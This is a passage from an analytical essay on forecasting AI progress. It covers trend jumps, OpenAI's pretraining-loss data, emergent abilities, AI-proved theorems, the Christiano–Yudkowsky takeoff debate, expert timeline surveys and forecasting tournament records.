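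Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. However, they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast also fit the data well.

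There is also a less dramatic explanation for the faster pace. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. If so, the leading edge of AI has doubled its pace only once since 2023, and forecasters should not expect it to double again every year.

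### A sharp fall in pretraining loss

The most abrupt change in the recent data is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a large amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and one of 50% gives 0.69, so lower is better. Pretraining loss is the average over many such predictions.

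*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

By that calculation, this comes closer to a discontinuity than anything in the index. But the data cover only 13 models from one company, tested on a small sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

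The old rate may also have been unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the model it finished around March 2026 contained two years of delayed research, and the company then had spare computing power for further gains. The fall would be a one-time catch-up. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that METR should have considered it as the default explanation.

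Loss also doesn't track everything a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the best models' capability. A forecaster watching the capability index would therefore have noticed the change in 2024, when loss was almost flat, while one watching loss would have noticed it in 2026.

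### The case for a plateau

Some researchers expected progress to slow down. METR had found that models' "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that they complete with a 50% success rate, doubled every seven months. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to the same 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the curve had passed its steepest point in June 2025.

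An S-shaped curve of this kind is steepest at half its ceiling. METR's estimates were about an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August. Doubling those estimates puts the curve's ceiling somewhere between three and five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was about 14.5 hours. Even the low end of its range, about six hours, is above that ceiling, so the simple version of the plateau has failed.

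Their main model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic ability a model gets from pretraining and one for reasoning. The first was steepest in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, so growth should now be slowing. The fall in OpenAI's loss since February contradicts the first curve. The second has been testable for only a few months, because the model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026. November's record index scores are early evidence against a slowdown. Ge and colleagues did allow for this possibility. They expected a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough, and they presented it as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

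They also prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects and each follows an S-shaped curve, their combined effect can look exponential until the last one levels off. An exponential trend in AI may therefore already include a series of breakthroughs, and anyone who extends it is assuming that more will come. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for every expected breakthrough could count some of them twice.

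### Emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples included three-digit addition, where accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

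Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from the scoring. Most of the examples used one of two scores that give no credit for nearly right answers. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits in each sum, the same models improved smoothly. On multiple-choice tasks, replacing the share of correct answers with the Brier score had a similar effect.

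This explains the curves well, but it doesn't make the abilities less sudden for a user. An accountant has no use for a sum with one wrong digit. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss improved smoothly while scores stayed near zero. But nobody could tell in advance how low the loss had to go before a given ability became useful, so the smooth trend wasn't enough to forecast when that would happen.

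### Famous theorems as a test case

The mathematics results of 2026 may be a larger example of abrupt progress. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can approximately solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson covered it in a post called *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Problems, and that summer top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one.

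The number of famous open problems solved by AI jumped from almost none to several within a year, but steady gains could have produced the same jump. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model makes 1,000 independent attempts at it. A computer can check each finished proof, so failed attempts cost only money.

| Success rate per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
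|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.000009% | 0.009% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 95% can greatly increase its chance of solving a problem that takes many steps. A forecaster who looked only at solved problems would have had no warning of this increase.

Real attempts are not independent, because if a proof needs an idea that the model can't produce, a thousand attempts will fail for the same reason. The best argument for a true jump is that these proofs needed new ideas, and models may have suddenly gained the ability to produce them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof introduces a completely new construction.

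The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that steadily rising ability crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's mathematics measure was already rising two to three times as fast for reasoning models by April, before any of the three results. With a trend that steep, models would pass from one level of difficulty to the next within months. But no continuous score exists for research-level originality, so nobody can check directly whether it rose smoothly. A record of attempts on less famous problems, including failures, would help settle this, because if ability rose steadily, success rates on easier open problems should have climbed first.

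### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued for years about whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that world output would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argues mainly that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be making money from it. With many companies competing and spending heavily to improve the same abilities, a huge leap would require all of them to have missed something valuable.

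AI Impacts' data offer some support for this. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. Builders seldom maximise a ship's size for its own sake, so large gains can go unused until someone wants them. But if gw is right about the history of OpenAI's pretraining, a leading company left large gains unused for two years in an area that mattered to it, which is a counterexample.

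Yudkowsky argues that smooth changes in a system can have abrupt effects, especially once AI improves AI. Suppose each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce k further units. One initial unit then leads to 1/(1 − k) units in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. At k = 1 the total has no limit. If k rises slowly, progress will look normal for a long time and then speed up abruptly. He also doubts that smooth curves help much in predicting particular abilities. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, written when OpenAI published its loss figures, he remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

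Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more about the future than about the past. Broad measures of AI progress have so far changed mostly as Christiano would expect, with the pace doubling and individual jumps equal to months of progress, but particular abilities have arrived more as Yudkowsky would expect. METR found that AI now speeds up its own development, so k is the number to track, and we can't tell from years when k was small what will happen as it nears 1.

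### Jumps, faster trends and thresholds

Most of these cases involve more than one kind of change, but the main one usually determines what a forecaster should have done differently.

| Case | Most likely kind of change | What would have improved the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Jump | An explicit chance of a large gain |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | Threshold | Tracking the range and speed of planes |
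| First reasoning models, 2024 | Small jump, then a faster trend | A chance of a jump beforehand, a new trend line afterwards |
| Anthropic's models since late 2025 | Faster trend, perhaps with a jump at Mythos | Updating the trend and including unreleased models |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026 | Jump or faster trend | A chance of delayed gains arriving together |
| Famous theorems, 2026 | Probably a threshold | Tracking success on easier open problems |

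The loss data are the hardest to classify, but data from more models would help. If the fall was a catch-up, the loss should soon go back to falling at about its old rate, and a forecaster who extends the new line will overestimate progress. If AI is now finding better training methods by itself, the loss should keep falling by 0.156 a year or more. A forecaster who expects the old rate to return will then predict a loss about 0.13 too high after one year, an error equal to six years of progress at the old rate.

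## Expert predictions of AI timelines

The best-known early AI forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Correcting these forecasts for status quo bias, by predicting even faster progress, would have made them less accurate.

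Less publicized researchers were more cautious. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when human-level machines would arrive, and most answered twenty years, fifty years or more than fifty.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 statements about the future of AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the paper's comparison of experts with non-experts, which had shown similar predictions, was based on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded the type of argument behind each prediction, not who made it. The collection is also mostly public statements, which people who expect AI soon have more reason to make. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later.

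It can be reasonable to keep predicting that AI is twenty years away. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, however long people have already waited, the average remaining wait is always twenty years. Under that assumption, someone who gave this forecast in 1960, 1980 and 2000 would be right each time, even though the predicted date kept moving back.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish in leading AI venues almost the same questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation is vague about the topic to reduce self-selection by people with strong views. In 2023, about 15% of the invited researchers replied. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and expected AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

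The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the year in which the combined forecast for each question reaches a 50% probability.

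| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the later date as including time for economic deployment, but respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

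Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect the question format. People who got the occupation question first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that the answers imply two human generations in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people while the world stays much the same. He suspects that respondents assumed "things will be normal and develop at normal pace". If so, they showed a clear status quo bias.

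Experts answer the same question differently depending on its format. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines doing every task. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts still moved earlier, since even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Language models may be affected by format in the same way, so a planner who asks an AI forecaster for a date should probably also ask for probabilities by fixed years.

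The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Analysts fit a curve to the three points each person gives, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates such as 2116. The questions about fixed years usually stopped fifty years ahead, so for people who were asked those questions, the probabilities after about 2073 are extrapolated from the curve.

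Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human level since they started working in it, and extrapolated at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when researchers were asked directly about every task. This allowed for no acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. The researchers' direct forecast was therefore more cautious than a linear extrapolation from their own experience. Some of that caution makes sense, because AI can't do every task at human level until the slowest area gets there, while 19 years is the figure for a typical area.

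Researchers gave abrupt progress a real chance only when asked about the period after human-level AI. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Both medians were the same in 2016.

### Milestones that have come due

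Some of the shorter-term forecasts were fairly accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones with events up to ChatGPT's release and judged them "just right" overall. The blog Planned Obsolescence nevertheless reports that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both can be true, since the 2016 list also covered robots and computer games, and predictions that were too early can offset ones that were too late in an overall verdict.

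The most striking miss was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. By December 2024, the median had moved later, to about 2054, according to Todd. Todd reports that AI solved one Millennium Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

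If an event is equally likely to happen in each year until it occurs, and the median forecast is thirty years, it has about a 4.5% chance of happening within the first two. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, especially since the worst error in a list of 39 tasks will usually be large.

A smaller panel of experts came closer in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040.

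### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that panel, asked panellists about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year in which they expected that agreement, assuming it happens.

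The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100. This assumption makes their median earlier than an unconditional one. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, the unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' two probabilities, so their unconditional median would be roughly 2057. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports earlier central estimates, in the 2030s, from prediction markets and models based on computing power.

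Superforecasters' AI timelines have changed considerably since 2022. In a tournament that year, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, compared with 2046 for experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The criteria for advanced AI were much easier to meet than the 2026 definition of AGI. A system had to pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing questioners that it is human), answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn one old video game.

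A 2022 survey after the tournament used a definition closer to AGI: cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, whereas their 2026 answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). The 2022 definition was stricter because it also covered physical work, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A panel's average can also change because different people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem on one question by comparing answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters over nine months. Respondents rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, who started lower and moved further.

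### The revision test

Rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If someone gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance but expects to give it 60% next year, they already have a reason to raise their estimate today. They can still expect news to change their mind, but if it is equally likely to raise the estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%, the average stays at 40%. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly.

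The test applies to probabilities and averages, and it can mislead when applied carelessly to dates. In the example with a 5% chance each year, there is a 95% chance that AI doesn't arrive in a given year, which moves the expected date one year later, and a 5% chance that it arrives nineteen years before the expected date. The average revision is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, so the forecaster has done nothing wrong. When an event could come suddenly, a good forecast of its date may move slightly later each year and then much earlier all at once.

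Researchers' predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. The date by which they expect AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier over the same two periods. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people from the 2016 survey were asked again in 2019, their combined date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

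By 2023, forecasts for 15 of the 18 individual tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later. Some of this shift may be automatic, because a forecast of 2020 for something that still hasn't happened has to move later. But someone who looked for a pattern in 2021 would have found forecasts either holding steady or moving later, and would have been wrong to expect them to keep moving later.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the 2024 results as "sooner than we thought". Even if this counts as a third consecutive move earlier for the every-task date, three such moves would happen by chance one time in eight if earlier and later moves were equally likely. Five in a row would happen by chance one time in thirty-two, or about 3%, but would take five years of annual surveys to observe.

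Having thousands of respondents hardly makes the forecasts more accurate, because they all react to the same news. Grace and colleagues found that the thirteen-year shift between 2022 and 2023 was too large to be sampling error, so opinion really did change. The earlier opinion may still have been reasonable, since ChatGPT may have been strong new evidence.

Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. If the two were equally likely, halfway was the right average, even though it proved too low when the faster pace continued. Forecasting only halfway every time the trend sped up would be a bias. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

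### Forecasts that came too early

Todd finds that over the eighteen months to October 2026, company leaders mostly expected slightly too much AI progress, while most other groups expected too little. As a rule of thumb, developments that leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to eighteen months.

A delay of up to a year made the wait up to three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio applied to a five-year forecast, the event could come ten years late. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected very powerful AI within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Neither period is over, so Todd's favourable verdict covers only the leaders' short-range predictions. Leaders have seen models that the public hasn't, which should help them most with predictions a few months ahead, but they also have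 an incentive to impress investors.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. The one success was a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The other four were too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
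- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

These forecasts aren't representative, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones, but they do show that optimism about AI can be wrong.

Hinton expected software to read scans better than radiologists do, and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. His prediction failed partly because radiologists do more than read scans, and because hospitals have to approve, buy and take responsibility for the software. Companies made a similar mistake with self-driving cars. Between 2017 and 2022, many expected full autonomy within a few years, and some, such as Cruise, later gave up.

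Recent underestimates have mostly been about what models can do on tests and well-defined problems. A planner who responds by moving every AI forecast earlier could easily repeat Hinton's error when forecasting AI's effects on hospitals or the labour market. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

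*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It was one of the most aggressive forecasts of its time. Todd reports that its authors have since compared it with events and judged that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast. At 80% of the scenario's pace, a milestone it places two years away would take two and a half years.

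Such an average can hide errors in opposite directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. One of the scenario's graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that an earlier score had averaged revenue with company valuation. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while valuation had grown at only 44% of the predicted speed but had since caught up.

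Todd also points out that *AI 2027* described the most likely path, not the median one. Development could take decades longer than on the most likely path but only a few years less, so the median date is later than the most likely date. Progress should therefore usually be somewhat slower than in such a scenario, even if every judgment behind it was correct.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows a similar pattern among other forecasters. They moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, but only Todd did so in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

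Forecasters shifted to later dates in 2025 in response to evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that people in the industry had hoped reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would also improve models at messier work, where answers are harder to check. There was a precedent for this, since training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well from one kind of request to another. During 2025 reasoning models became much better at the checkable subjects, but the improvement didn't spread in the same way. Anyone who extrapolated from the 2025 revisions to forecasts alone would have been wrong about 2026.

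By mid-2026 Kokotajlo's simplest method was to extend a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. He estimated that they were working twice as fast as they would without AI, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. He guessed that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the speed-up reached 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The calculation includes no sudden jump and gives an early date only because the trend is steep.

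## Human forecasting tournaments: rare events and AI progress

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same precisely worded questions, and the organizers score their answers after the deadlines pass. The results are a more reliable record than public statements because they include every question, however badly the forecasts turn out.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2015. Participants made more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, mostly about world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, came from Tetlock's research group and later led to the company Good Judgment. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

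The million forecasts cover only 500 outcomes, so they are a weaker check on calibration at low probabilities than their number suggests. The organisers also avoided events that experts thought very unlikely, so many of the very low forecasts probably came late, when a deadline was days away and nothing had happened yet. Accuracy on those forecasts is weak evidence that someone can foresee an abrupt change a year ahead.

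A hundred questions can be too few to reveal a serious error in forecasts of very unlikely events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events whose true chance is 3%, there is a 20% chance that at most one of them happens. The forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated, although they were only a third of the true chance.

The Good Judgment Project improved its tournament scores by moving the crowd's average away from 50%, as designers of AI forecasters now do. The plain average had therefore tended to give unlikely events too much probability, partly because each person knew only some of the relevant facts and hedged. On Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on the main feed resolve "no", so leaning toward the status quo usually helps there too.

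### Two sharp changes that forecasters missed

On 20 February 2020, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19 a month later. The total was then about 75,000 and growing slowly, because nearly all the cases were in China, where lockdowns were working. The thousand or so cases elsewhere then doubled roughly every four days, and the world total passed 200,000 before the deadline. A trend line through the total could hardly have predicted this, because cases outside China were still such a small share of it.

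Metaculus's professional forecasters made a similar mistake in 2024, when they gave a 6% chance that China's youth unemployment rate for August would exceed 18%. The rate had leapt in July. It usually falls again at that time of year, and the professionals relied on this seasonal pattern, as Metaculus explains. The spike continued instead. (A group of bots had given 62%.)

In both cases, forecasters trusted a pattern that had just stopped applying. On the 2012 question about Syrian refugees, forecasters instead erred by giving too little weight to a trend that was still continuing.

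Cases like these become known because the forecasts went wrong, and Metaculus lists the Chinese question among those with the widest gaps between bots and professionals. They can't show that forecasts of 3% or 6% are usually too low. Showing that would require a set of questions chosen in advance.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed a new generation of tournaments that would score short-term forecasts and advance long-range debates about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Williams and the institute. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and argued with one another so the institute could see whether people with opposing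 views would change their minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI.

Forecasters made large errors on climate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

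Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but the median didn't beat the trend rule.

Some of the rules' success came from rare events not happening, so the comparison doesn't prove that people expected too much change in general. But it is evidence against the idea that tournament forecasters favor the status quo on every subject.

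On AI, the institute reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
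| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. They were related, because the same new methods raised several scores at once. But however closely they were related, the chance of all four happening couldn't exceed the lowest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' record on these questions, but it is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' record.

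The Olympiad result was less sudden than the 2.3% forecast suggests. The tournament's forecasts dated from 2022, and in July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of a gold medal. A forecaster who was still updating by then could have corrected most of the error.

Experts expected more change than superforecasters on both climate questions and on all four AI questions. Their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate and more accurate on AI. Specialists may simply expect more progress in whatever field they work in, so the AI experts may have been more accurate because AI happened to progress that much, rather than because they had better insight.

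Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on the post who had read the tournament's full report said the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. Another commenter suspected groupthink, with people deferring to superforecasters because of their good record elsewhere.

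The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks of the coming century, which makes that record a poor guide to long-range questions. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The surprise of 2022

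Participants in the 2022 tournament had recent evidence that AI forecasts could be far too low. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the forecasting platform Hypermind on how well AI would do on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks a year later. Planned Obsolescence gives the results.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
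|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. Steinhardt's own guess had been even lower, and he believed most of his colleagues expected lower scores than he did. His later review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), places the actual scores in the far right tail of the forecasts.

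The forecasters had reasonable grounds for caution. The researchers who created MATH had written that scores were rising very slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Nearly all the gain then came from one model, Google's Minerva, which had extra training on mathematical and scientific text and appeared at the very end of the forecast period. At the six percentage points a year the forecasters expected, the rise from 7% to 50% would have taken about seven years. If their expected pace is measured in log-odds instead, it would have taken nearly four years. By either measure, this is close to a discontinuity, at least on this one test.

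Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year, and they were good even though he had just been badly surprised. The July 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution on MATH and at the 66th on MMLU. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts at about the same time, but theirs were too low on both benchmarks.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

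A later group of forecasters began with much higher expectations. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. It recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X, and 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

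Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 around the time of the survey, which changed some of the starting figures.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
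| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters showed little sign of a general status quo bias on the benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on the other two. o3 had already produced most of the twentyfold rise they predicted on FrontierMath before many of them answered, so that forecast was less bold than it looks.

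Few respondents explained their answers on Cybench. Epoch AI read those explanations and found that some people had called the test hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that breaks into computers would attract unwelcome scrutiny. A better understanding of AI progress wouldn't have helped the second group, because they were forecasting what companies would publish.

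The revenue forecast was low by nearly half. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the real total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed only about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple.

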